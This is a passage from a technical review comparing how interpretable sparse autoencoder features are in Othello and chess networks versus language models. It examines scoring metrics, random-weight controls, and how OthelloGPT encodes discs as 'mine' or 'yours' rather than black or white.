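Huben's test requires one feature to do all the work for a square. To see how demanding this is, take a feature that fires only when its fact holds, but misses some cases, so its precision is 1 and its recall is r. Now pick one position where the fact holds and one where it doesn't. With probability r, the feature fires on the first position and ranks the pair correctly. Otherwise it is silent on both, and a tie counts as half:

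AUROC = r + (1 − r)/2 = (1 + r)/2

A perfectly precise feature needs a recall above 0.8 to get an AUROC above 0.9. The four features that each cover a different quarter of the positions with a knight on f3 have an AUROC of 0.625 each, so none would pass, even though together they give the right answer every time. The bar of 0.7 that Du and colleagues used is much easier to pass, since a perfectly precise feature needs a recall of just over 0.4.

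A few months after Huben's study, Karvonen and colleagues introduced board reconstruction, a score that instead pools all the high-precision features. This is close to the test Bloom had asked for, and the best Othello dictionary scored 0.95. The score also ignores empty squares, the only state Huben's first SAE could classify, so the 0.95 reflects only the harder task of identifying who owns each disc.

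So a dictionary can fail Huben's test badly and still contain almost the whole board, spread across separate features. Opinion seems to have shifted as the measure changed. For example, Cao and colleagues cite Huben's study among the evidence that SAEs can recover board states. But Karvonen and colleagues knew which features to pool because a program had labelled 1,000 games for them. Huben worried about someone without those labels, who would have the features but no easy way to tell which belong together.

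Besides changing the measure, Karvonen and colleagues used the original network, dictionaries up to eight times as large as Huben's, and roughly 14 times as many training activations. Their coverage score still rates each fact by its single best feature, so it should show how much the better dictionaries helped, but the answer depends on the scoring problem that Cao and colleagues noticed. If the published 0.52 is right, the typical best feature is only a little better than one that fires on every position (about 0.42), and Huben's negative result holds up on a better network. If the true figure is 0.78, larger and better-trained dictionaries have decent features for many single squares, and Huben's result is due more to his SAE than to game networks.

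### Too many facts are true at once

Sparse dictionaries rely on few concepts being active at a time, which doesn't fit an Othello board well. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained a smaller OthelloGPT with six layers and 128-entry vectors. They trained a separate dictionary of 1,024 features on the output of each MLP and each attention layer (the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the sequence).

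In the later MLP layers, L0, the number of active features, came close to 128. The vector itself has 128 numbers, so the dictionary's description is no shorter than the original. By comparison, He and colleagues cite a language-model dictionary that typically used 10 to 20 features for a 512-entry layer. They attribute the difference largely to Othello being a far simpler world than language, so that more of the features apply at any moment. Features also fired more often as the game went on and the board became more complex.

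A rough count supports this. In Othello, each of the 64 squares is always empty, mine or theirs, so 64 of the 192 facts hold in every position. A dictionary with one feature per fact would have an L0 of at least 64, even if it represented nothing else. Huben reasoned the same way when he accepted an SAE with about 122 active features. In chess, there are never more than 32 pieces on the board, so at most 32 of the 768 piece facts (about 4%) hold at once. Density is therefore a good reason to expect trouble in Othello, but a much weaker one in chess.

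L0 also depends on how researchers train the dictionary. He and colleagues say their own training was probably not optimal, and they suspect their sparsity penalty was too weak. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, and about 75% of the features in each dictionary were dead (they practically never fired). If that share holds in the later layers, only about 256 features were in use there, and around half of those were on at any moment. The eight SAE designs that Cao and colleagues tried with default settings had L0 values from 32.5 to 1,808 on the same kind of activations.

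Better dictionaries were also fairly dense. Cao and colleagues chose the best version of each design by averaging four scores: coverage, board reconstruction, variance explained and how well the network still predicted moves from the reconstructed activations. The chosen versions had an average L0 of 219 on 512-entry vectors. The choice of scores explains some of this density, since the last two tend to improve when more features are active. But 219 is more than three times what a square-by-square description would need, so He and colleagues' weak penalty can't be the only reason dictionaries for game networks are dense.

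He and colleagues also report that their dictionaries contain every type of feature known from probing, including who owns a disc, which squares are empty and which moves are legal. This is compatible with Huben's seemingly opposite result, because one example is enough to say that a type of feature exists, and He and colleagues do not count how many squares have a feature of each type.

### Boards are hard to read by eye

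Language models also have an advantage unrelated to sparsity, because people are good at reading text. Huben remarked that humans find themes in text for fun, whereas his brain was "very much not wired for analyzing Othello boards". He usually had to write a program to test a guess about a feature.

He and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. They show the 64 positions that most strongly activate one feature, and warn that it's hard to see a pattern in them and easy to imagine one. They built an interface that summarises the 2,048 positions, out of 1.2 million, that activate a feature most strongly, with separate maps of where the discs are, which squares are legal moves and where the last move was. For this feature the last-move map has a single bright square, so the feature means "the current move is f1", which isn't obvious from the 64 boards alone.

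If "interpretable" just means that a person can look at examples and describe the feature, features of Othello networks are probably less interpretable than many features of language models. Checking features against labels computed from the game state partly makes up for this, but only for concepts someone has thought to program.

### Do narrow worlds produce fewer readable features?

An older argument concerns the training data. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The paper proposed the "diversity hypothesis" that features tend to be readable at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data vary enough at that level.

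Hilton and colleagues did their work before the recent research on sparse dictionaries and used a different method. They measured how much each part of a hidden layer raised or lowered the agent's forecast of success, then compressed these measurements into eight features using non-negative matrix factorization, which describes data as sums of a few non-negative parts. Some of the features corresponded to coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

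To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on anywhere from 100 to 100,000 different levels, two agents for each number. Two researchers then rated how consistently each feature focused on the same objects and whether its effect on the forecast made sense. These are the averages, with the spread of the four ratings in the last column:

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Spread of ratings |
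|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

The trend is large and roughly follows how well the agents handle new levels. Hilton and colleagues attribute it to memorisation. An agent trained on 100 levels can learn roughly how many steps remain until the end, and its features respond to irrelevant background objects, whereas an agent trained on 100,000 has to recognise a buzzsaw wherever one appears.

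The ratings are not very reliable. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had seen, and they stopped rating once the trend looked clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

It also predicts that networks trained on board games will have some readable features. CoinRun varies the layout of objects but keeps the same graphics and rules, and readable features turned up mainly in the one layer that represents objects. Earlier layers seemed to hold memorised colour patterns, and later ones held mixtures that were hard to decipher. OthelloGPT learned from random games, so its positions vary enormously while the rules stay fixed. By analogy, we should expect readable features for what is on the board and less readable ones for how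 the rules apply to it. Text varies at many more levels, from spelling to subject matter, so a language model should have more kinds of readable feature.

Nobody seems to have repeated the CoinRun experiment with sparse dictionaries. The closest later result is from 2024 and is summarised by Cao and colleagues. Vafa and others compared an OthelloGPT trained on random games with one trained on championship games, which are presumably much less varied. The championship version might allow a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. When the researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games.

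This fits the idea that narrow data lead to memorisation, but it concerns how coherent the network's representation of the board is, and the researchers did not examine dictionary features. Training SAEs on both networks and scoring them against the same board labels would be a direct test. It wouldn't need much compute, as SAE training took Cao and colleagues 8 to 16 hours.

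## The case that language features read as well and the measures differ

A third view is that language features are at least as easy to read as game features, because people read text more easily than board positions, and that the opposite impression comes from comparing numbers that measure different things. The evidence that the numbers measure different things is strong. The evidence that language features are easier to read is weaker, because many of the scores behind it have turned out to be easy to achieve.

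### How researchers score a description

Researchers usually interpret a language-model feature by collecting the passages where it is most active and looking for a theme. Bricken and colleagues (2023) and Templeton and colleagues (2024) popularised this method. A large dictionary has too many features for people to read through, so researchers have one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict where the feature fires.

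In the older version of this method, called simulation, the second model predicts the feature's strength on every token (a word or piece of a word). *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. Run the network on 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text, and record the feature's strength on every token as a whole number from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest strengths, show GPT-4 five of them with the strengths attached, and ask it to explain when the feature fires.
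3. Give the explanation to GPT-3.5, and ask it to predict the strengths in five other highly active fragments and five random ones.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. This is the feature's score.

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so newer methods use yes-or-no questions. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes two. In detection, the judging model predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it receives a passage with some tokens marked and predicts whether those tokens activate the feature.

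SAEBench, a set of tests for language-model SAEs that Adam Karvonen and others published in 2025, uses detection. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes its score as

Score = (1/M) Σₘ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ]

where yₘ is 1 if the feature fires in passage m and 0 if it doesn't, and ŷₘ is the judge's prediction. The score is simply the share of M passages that the judge gets right.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, scored 200 random features from each dictionary. GPT-4o-mini read up to 15 of the passages that activated a feature most strongly and wrote a description of the feature. A separate copy then used the description to judge whether each of 100 passages activated the feature, as half of them did. Features from a standard SAE on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, averaged 0.90, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

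### How well people do

Paulo and Belrose tested features without using descriptions, since a feature can be clear even if its description is bad. They showed the judge five passages, four of which activated the feature about equally strongly, and asked for the odd one out. People found it 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When the passages came from the top of the feature's activation range, people found it 78% of the time. A third of the 56 features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

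The researchers took this test themselves, so other readers might do worse. *SAEExplainer* (2026) instead used three recruited annotators, who read a description and then chose which of two similar passages activated the feature. With the best description method, they chose correctly for an average of 43.67 out of 50 features, or 87%.

This is fairly good evidence that people can interpret many language features. It also comes from a harder test than the one Lin and colleagues gave chess players, who rated how consistent a feature's activations looked but didn't have to predict anything. But neither language study included game features, so the two studies don't show which kind is easier to interpret.

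### Why 0.90 and 0.48 are not comparable

Karvonen and colleagues' best coverage score for chess pieces was 0.48, well below 0.90, but the two scores measure different things. Coverage tests features against a fixed list of facts, while automated scoring lets a language model write whatever description fits. The four features that split up "knight on f3" have an F1 of only 0.4 each, but with an accurate description such as "knight on f3 and pawn on e4", each could get an almost perfect automated score. Automated scoring also doesn't penalize a language model's dictionary for lacking a feature, such as one for sarcasm.

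The score also depends on the mix of test passages. Suppose a feature activates in one passage out of a thousand, and a judge using its description correctly classifies 90% of the passages that activate it and 90% of those that don't. On a test with equal numbers of each, the score is 0.90. In a million ordinary passages, the judge would match the description to 900 of the 1,000 that activate the feature, but also to 99,900 that don't. If the feature were scored like a chess feature, as a predictor of whether the description fits, it would have a precision of 0.9, a recall of about 0.009 and an F1 of about 0.02.

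A judge could also score 0.90 by recognising 80% of the activating passages and wrongly accepting none of the others, which would give an F1 of 0.89. The same automated score is therefore compatible with almost any F1. A test with 50 non-activating passages per feature is too small to estimate precisely how often the description fits passages where the feature is inactive.

Even within language, scores with similar names are hard to compare. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, also used detection, but on a smaller model (Pythia-160M) and with AUROC instead of accuracy. Their averages on four collections of text were far below 0.90:

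| Study | Test | Score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | Detection by a language model, accuracy | 0.90 | 0.50 (guessing) |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Detection by a language model, AUROC | 0.66–0.69 | 0.50 (guessing) |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Simulation, correlation | 0.57–0.71 | 0 (guessing) |
| Paulo and Belrose | People find the odd passage out of five | 65% | 20% (guessing) |
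| *SAEExplainer* | People choose between two passages | 87% | 50% (guessing) |
| Karvonen and colleagues, chess | F1 of the best feature for each piece position | 0.48 | 0.11 (random-weight network) |

van der Ben and colleagues then measured how much scores depend on choices that have nothing to do with the dictionary. They varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the description and the wording of the description. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the SAE did, on all four measures they tried. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the SAE design for less than 7%.

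Averages over many features were steadier than scores for individual features. But for three of the four measures, the ten best features on one random draw of examples had no reliable overlap with the ten best on another. A feature's score can legitimately vary between text collections, since a feature for programming code should behave differently on Wikipedia, but it should not depend on which examples happen to be drawn. If drawing new examples can change a score this much, we can learn very little from comparing scores between a chess paper and a language paper that use different models, data and judges.

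### Good scores without reading the description

A judge might also do well for reasons unrelated to the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with descriptions and scores. The software behind these runs marks a fixed number of tokens in every non-activating passage. It usually marks more tokens in these passages than in activating ones, with averages of 3.6 and 1.9 respectively.

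The number of marks alone usually reveals the answer. A rule that knows the fixed number and answers "yes" whenever the count differs from it was right 96.9% of the time, weighting activating and non-activating passages equally. The language models that had read the descriptions were right 83.8% of the time. A second rule, which was not told the fixed number and instead compared mark counts within a run, reached 90.2% on the features that Chen had set aside for testing, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

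Chen did not find that the language models were using this clue, and removing it left the average score of the one judge tested unchanged. In a separate simulation test on passages cut at random places, predictions from the real descriptions had a correlation of 0.33 with the true strengths, compared with 0.01 for descriptions shuffled between features. So the descriptions contain real information, but a score of 0.84 doesn't show how much. Chen recommends reporting every score beside the best one achievable without the description. Karvonen and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in chess by excluding pieces on their starting squares.

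### Networks that have learned nothing

Replacing the trained chess network with a random-weight one reduced the dictionary's board reconstruction score almost to zero. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar control on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on copies with random weights, then scored 100 features from each with fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped.

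They also gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so that the same word no longer had a consistent representation. Scores fell nearly to chance. This suggests that the random-weight networks did well because they still preserved the identity of each word. Their features tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens, such as "trainers" or "small", which made them easy to describe. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but this did not raise their fuzzing scores.

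Heap and colleagues suggest that the chess results differed because of the data. A concept like "serendipitous" is rare in language, so the sparse patterns in text line up with meanings, but a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare.

The scoring method seems at least as likely an explanation. A network with random weights can easily pass on that the current word is "trainers", which is enough for a good automated score. It can also pass on that the current character in a chess game is "N", but this helps little when the score depends on identifying where the pieces stand. Karvonen and colleagues' random chess network might have done well if they had scored written descriptions, and Heap and colleagues' random language models would probably have done badly if tested for facts that a network must work out from many words.

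The models also differ in size. Random weights scored relatively poorly in the smallest Pythia models, and the gap between random and trained weights narrowed as the models grew. The chess network has only about 25 million parameters, so we should expect a clearer gap from its size alone.

### Dictionaries that have learned little

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and restricted the dictionary instead. In their mildest version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs averaged 0.87 on the automated score, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones.

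Shi and colleagues say such directions barely move, which is too strong. In Gemma-2-2B, where activation vectors have 2,304 entries, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. That leaves a lot of room for learning, and the part of the SAE that determines when each feature fires was free to change.

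Dictionaries with completely fixed random directions did worse on some tests. One explained 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for its fully trained counterpart. When the researchers instead fixed the part that determines when features fire, about 30% of the features still had automated scores above 0.7. Training improves a dictionary, but a high automated score is weak evidence that a particular feature reflects something the language model has learned.

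The same paper includes a test with a known answer. The researchers built artificial activations, each with 100 entries, from 3,200 "true" features. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%. An automated score would not reveal the missing features, because it is computed only for features in the dictionary.

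### Features that fail to fire

A description can fit every passage where a feature fires even if the feature misses many similar passages. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) test for such misses by showing a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and asking it to write ten new ones like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

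They tested this on an SAE with about a million features. Of the 1,347 features with an automated score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. The quality of the new passages does not seem to explain these failures. Human annotators rated 79% of 62 passages that had failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the feature.

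Tian and colleagues say that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but they found only 82 such features among 1,347, or 6%. The true share may be higher, because they excluded 79% of the features they sampled. Some were too rare to provide 15 examples, and others stopped firing when they shortened the passages. Average sensitivity also falls as dictionaries grow, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

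Sensitivity is an easier test than recall. The language model imitates the feature's own examples, so a feature for "knight on f3 and pawn on e4" would be tested only on new positions with both pieces in place. It could have a sensitivity of 1 and still fail to activate on most positions with a knight on f3. The sensitivity of 0.85 for language features therefore doesn't mean that they miss fewer cases than chess features do.

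Knowing when a feature fires also does not establish what it does. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compared features' directions with the model's vocabulary to see which words each feature makes more likely. On average across layers, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models pointed to a coherent group of words. That share depends heavily on three cut-offs, each set at the median of one chosen layer.

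Their intervention is more informative. They removed features that point to a coherent group of words and measured how the model's score for the top word changed. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing such a feature changed the score more than removing a matched feature without a coherent group. The other features may still have important functions, such as directing attention between positions, that nobody would discover by reading the passages where they fire.

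### Language tasks with an answer key

Some tests of language model features do have labels. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses a task whose relevant variables are known in advance, so features can be tested as classifiers for them. This is close to what coverage does for chess, but with a much smaller list of concepts.

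SAEBench includes a broader version of this test, called sparse probing. Its labels include a person's profession, the sentiment of a product review, the language of a text, the programming language of code and the topic of a news story. For each label, the test picks the feature whose average strength differs most between positive and negative examples, then trains a classifier on that feature alone. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, these classifiers reached an accuracy of 0.72 with fully trained SAEs and 0.69 with their restricted SAEs.

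These labels are much looser than "knight on f3". A football feature would help identify sports news without representing sports in general, so a feature can classify well without being clear. Korznikov and colleagues also point out that, with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a label by chance. Chance matches also affect coverage in chess, but the random-weight network scored only 0.11 on that measure.

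SAEBench also includes a causal test based on RAVEL, an earlier benchmark of facts about things such as cities. Researchers replace some feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. The restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. SAEs with completely fixed random directions scored 0.57–0.62, so the test does detect a difference when the dictionary has learned little enough.

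### Language features for a Diplomacy player

In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray each other as they compete for territory on a map of Europe. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a large language model, Qwen3-235B, to play the game and used SAE features to study how its behaviour changed. The features came from a different model, Gemma 3 27B. The researchers fed it transcripts of the games and recorded which features fired, so the features describe what the player wrote and not its internal activity.

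The features worked well for habits that show up in short stretches of text. During training, the player increasingly took on the persona of Napoleon. It also sent more duplicate messages, presumably because each message earned a small reward, and wrote more duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Simple text searches confirmed both kinds of duplication. A feature for the command that ends a phase of the game distinguished a successful training run from a failed one at step 6, three steps before their rewards diverged.

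The features largely failed to capture strategy that develops over a whole game. For example, they did not show a growing tendency to form alliances against Germany, which appeared in a language model's summaries of the transcripts.

Three developers of the game environment rated 54 hypotheses about how play changed, without knowing where each had come from. These are the shares they judged clear enough to apply to new examples and worth exploring further:

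| Source of hypothesis | Clear | Worth exploring |
|---|---|---|
| Single features | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Groups of related features | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Summaries by a language model | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The researchers then tested whether the hypotheses were useful by asking 32 volunteers which of two excerpts came from later in training, first without a hypothesis and then with one. Accuracy improved for 7 of the 12 hypotheses from feature groups, but for only 1 of the 6 from summaries, the source that the developers had rated highest. When language models had acted as judges earlier, 26 of 29 hypotheses from feature groups had given a significant improvement.

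The excerpts were only 250 tokens long, which puts hypotheses about long-term strategy at a disadvantage. The results for individual hypotheses are also rough, since there were 277 responses for 18 hypotheses, and the published changes all appear to use the same baseline accuracy of about 48%. Even so, the study shows that people can find a description clear and still be unable to use it, which is a reason for caution about ratings of chess features as well.

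Yan and colleagues also added ten of the feature-based hypotheses to the instructions of an untrained player, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report a p-value of 0.006, but the published means and spreads give that value only with 20 games per condition. The paper describes ten, which would give a p-value of about 0.05. The result is encouraging, but they tested the hypotheses together, so it doesn't show which ones helped.

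### What a fair comparison needs

The cleanest comparison would start with two networks of the same size and design, one trained on game records and the other on ordinary text. Researchers would train the same kind of SAE on both, at the same depth and on the same number of activations. This would remove the size difference that complicates comparing the chess and Pythia controls.

Sparsity is harder to match. Cao and colleagues' best Othello dictionaries averaged 219 active features for 512-entry vectors, or 43% of the number of entries. Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B had between 80 and 320 for 2,304-entry vectors, or 3–14%. At 3%, an Othello dictionary would have only about 15 active features to describe 64 squares. It would be better to train dictionaries at several levels of sparsity for each kind of network and compare the whole range.

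Descriptions of both kinds of feature also need to be based on the same number of examples and kept to the same length limit, since a longer description can cover more exceptions. An automated comparison would probably still favour text, because language models have trouble describing chess features. The odd-one-out test avoids this problem if people do the judging, though chess features would need judges who play chess. The test doesn't depend on text, either, and *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a version of it to 141 features of a protein model.

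A comparison should also score both networks in both ways. The first test would sample random features from each dictionary to find out how readable a typical feature is. The second would use a list of facts that a program can check, fixed before anyone looks at the features. For text, these could include whether a word is inside quotation marks or how many brackets are open in a piece of code. The facts would have to be about equally common in the games and the text, because F1 depends on how common a fact is.

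Every score would need the same controls, including a network with random weights, a dictionary with fixed random directions, and descriptions shuffled between features. Repeating the test on new random samples would show whether any difference between games and text is larger than the sampling noise.

None of the studies described here makes this comparison. Heap and colleagues discuss the chess control alongside their own results but scored only language models.

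## Pieces encoded as mine and yours

A program can label an Othello disc by colour (black or white) or by owner (the player about to move or the opponent). OthelloGPT's activations encode the owner, so the same feature can look perfect or nearly useless depending on which labels researchers score it against. This could mean that game features are less clear than they seem, or only that the analysts' first guess about the labels was wrong.

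### Probing for black and white

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate above 20% at every layer, while nonlinear probes with one hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%.

The linear probes did badly on colour, even though their overall error rate was only about 20%. Discs occupy about 53% of squares on average over a game, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be wrong on about 26.5% of squares. The linear probes were wrong on 26.7% of squares on a network with random weights, and the best linear probe on the trained network was wrong on 20.4%. If all those errors concerned colour, the best probe got the colour right for only about 60% of discs.

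Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was "nonlinear in an essential way". They also had good evidence that the network used it. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe's output for one square changed to a different state, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06.

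If this conclusion were correct, OthelloGPT would not store discs as directions, so there would be no simple disc features for a sparse dictionary to recover.

### A neuron that swapped colours

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda explains how he found a linear representation of the board. He suspected from the start that the nonlinear probes were combining simpler features that the network stored linearly. While looking through individual neurons, he noticed some that fired on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 responded to white on D1 and black on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to black on D1 and white on E2 on even-numbered moves. Black plays the odd moves, so in both cases the neuron responded when the opponent had D1 and the player to move had E2.

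Nanda then trained one linear probe on odd moves and another on even moves. Each was almost perfectly accurate on its own moves, and their directions were nearly exact opposites. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, he, Lee and Wattenberg relabelled the squares and trained a single probe on all moves:

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy in any layer |
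|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

They also repeated the causal test with a simpler edit. To give a disc to the other player, they added the probe's direction for the new owner to the activations at each layer. Over 1,000 positions, this reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, close to the 0.12 achieved earlier with gradient descent. To erase a disc, they added the "empty" direction, which reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

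The network also computes the board in relative terms, with pieces encoded as "mine" or "yours". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found attention heads (the parts of an attention layer that each fetch information from earlier moves) that attend only to one player's moves. He et al. used dictionary features to trace what two such heads do in their smaller OthelloGPT. They use "mine" for the player who has just moved, which reverses Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg's labels. In their example, three black discs are "mine" after Black plays move 7 and "yours" after White plays move 8. One head fetches information about these discs from move 7 and reverses their ownership. Another fetches information about a white disc from move 6 and leaves its ownership unchanged, because White also played that move.

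The relative board doesn't account for all of the network's play. From about move 30, OthelloGPT often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the whole board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg suggest that it has shortcuts for nearly full boards. But editing the board representation in these late positions still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network still uses it.

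### Why linear probes could not read colour

Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. If we write black as +1 and white as −1, the disc's colour is the product c = m·p:

| Owner (m) | Player to move (p) | Colour (c = m·p) |
|---|---|---|
| Mine (+1) | Black (+1) | Black (+1) |
| Mine (+1) | White (−1) | White (−1) |
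| Yours (−1) | Black (+1) | White (−1) |
| Yours (−1) | White (−1) | Black (+1) |

A linear probe that reads m and p calculates am + bp + k, for some fixed numbers a, b and k, and answers "black" when the result is positive. To get both black cases right, it needs

a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0

Adding these gives 2k > 0, so k must be positive. To get both white cases right, it needs

a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0

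Adding these gives 2k < 0, so k must be negative. No probe can satisfy both conditions, and the best possible rule gets three of the four cases right. Ordinary training may do worse. If the four cases are equally common, colour has no correlation with m or with p alone, and the usual training loss is lowest when a, b and k are all zero. The probe then gives black and white a probability of 50% each.

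A nonlinear probe needs only two hidden units to get all four right:

c = ReLU(m + p) + ReLU(−m − p) − 1

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Nanda guesses that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes learned something similar. If so, the nonlinearity was in the probes, not in the network's encoding. The formula also explains why his two probes were opposites. On odd moves p is always +1, so colour equals m, and on even moves colour equals −m.

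This argument assumes that OthelloGPT doesn't also compute the product and store it as a separate direction, which a linear probe could read. Storing it would help little in predicting legal moves, which stay the same if you swap both the colour of every disc and whose turn it is. With relative encoding, one set of rules therefore works for both players. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg note that the encoding makes perfect sense in hindsight for this reason.

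Empty squares have the same label whether pieces are labelled by colour or as mine and yours, and linear probes can distinguish them from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy after the first attention layer. This is why the linear probes for colour still classified most squares correctly.

### A perfect feature with an F1 of 0.5

The choice of labels matters just as much when scoring dictionary features. Suppose a feature fires exactly when the player to move has a disc on a certain square. Suppose also that we test it on 10,000 positions, half with Black to move, and that each player holds the square 27% of the time regardless of whose turn it is. The feature fires in 2,700 positions, and the player to move owns the disc in all of them.

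The feature can also be scored as a detector for "black disc on this square". It fires on 2,700 positions, and the disc is black in the 1,350 where Black is to move and white in the other 1,350. A black disc is on the square in 2,700 positions, and the feature misses the half in which White is to move. Its precision, recall and F1 are therefore all 0.5, and that F1 is not far above the 0.42 for a feature that fires on every position.

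The feature would also fail on other measures. Its AUROC would be about 0.66, below both Huben's threshold of 0.9 and the 0.7 that Du and colleagues used. A dictionary of only such features would score zero on board reconstruction because their precision is too low, even though they specify the owner of every disc.

Karvonen and colleagues knew about this problem. They found that interpretable SAE features in their networks typically describe the player to move, as in "my king is pinned" instead of "the white king is pinned". Even their example of a feature for a knight on f3 detects a knight that belongs to the player to move. Their list of facts used black and white, so they took activations only from the point just before White's moves. There, "mine" always means white, and the two sets of labels agree. (The Othello coverage of 0.52 is therefore not a result of this mistake, although it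 is close to 0.5.)

This solution can't distinguish a feature that follows colour from one that follows ownership. It also leaves open whether the features stay clear on Black's turns, which is a bigger question in chess than in Othello. White's and Black's pawns move in opposite directions, so swapping the players leaves the game unchanged only if you also turn the board round. The chess network takes ordinary notation as input, in which f3 is the same square for both players. "My knight on f3" is therefore usually a knight on a standard developing square when White is to move, but a black knight deep in White's half of the board when Black is. A feature that covers both would have a simple description, but the two situations have little in common strategically.

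### The same frame in other networks

In some networks, engineers built in the relative frame, so researchers don't have to discover it. LC0 receives the board oriented to the side to move, and according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a separate part of its input records which side that is. When Lin and colleagues describe an LC0 feature as detecting an opponent's knight, they are using the terms of the network's input. An analyst who had read the input format would be unlikely to start by classifying pieces as black or white.

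Most of the evidence from networks that had to learn the mine/yours frame comes from Othello. Zhang, Hazineh and Chiu, in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, also found a linear representation of opposing pieces that influences the network's decisions. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* adds that they found linear board representations even in transformers with one layer and one attention head. Nanda mentions that Haoxing Du had made the same observation about networks that play Go.

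Relative labels are now the normal starting point for work on OthelloGPT. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) label discs as "current" or "opponent". Their linear probes are 99% accurate, and the network makes almost no errors after an edit, even when they change several squares at once. They take the relative labels as given and ask whether the directions for different squares share a structure.

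### What the mistake says about game features

Once researchers know the mine/yours frame, the features and neurons that depend on it become easy to describe. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* used decision trees to predict each neuron's activity from the relative state of the board, the last move and the discs it flipped. Trees with at most four yes-or-no questions explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. The frame also makes rules shorter. In relative terms, the rule for Nanda's neuron is "D1 is theirs and E2 is mine" (plus an empty square next to them). In terms of colour, it would need one version for Black's turn and another for White's.

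Features that encode pieces as mine and yours are clear, but they look unclear when researchers check them against black and white labels. Having a ground truth is therefore less of an advantage than it first appears, because the rules of Othello determine the state of the board but not which description of it the network uses. Scores based on black and white labels would be objective and repeatable, but misleadingly low.

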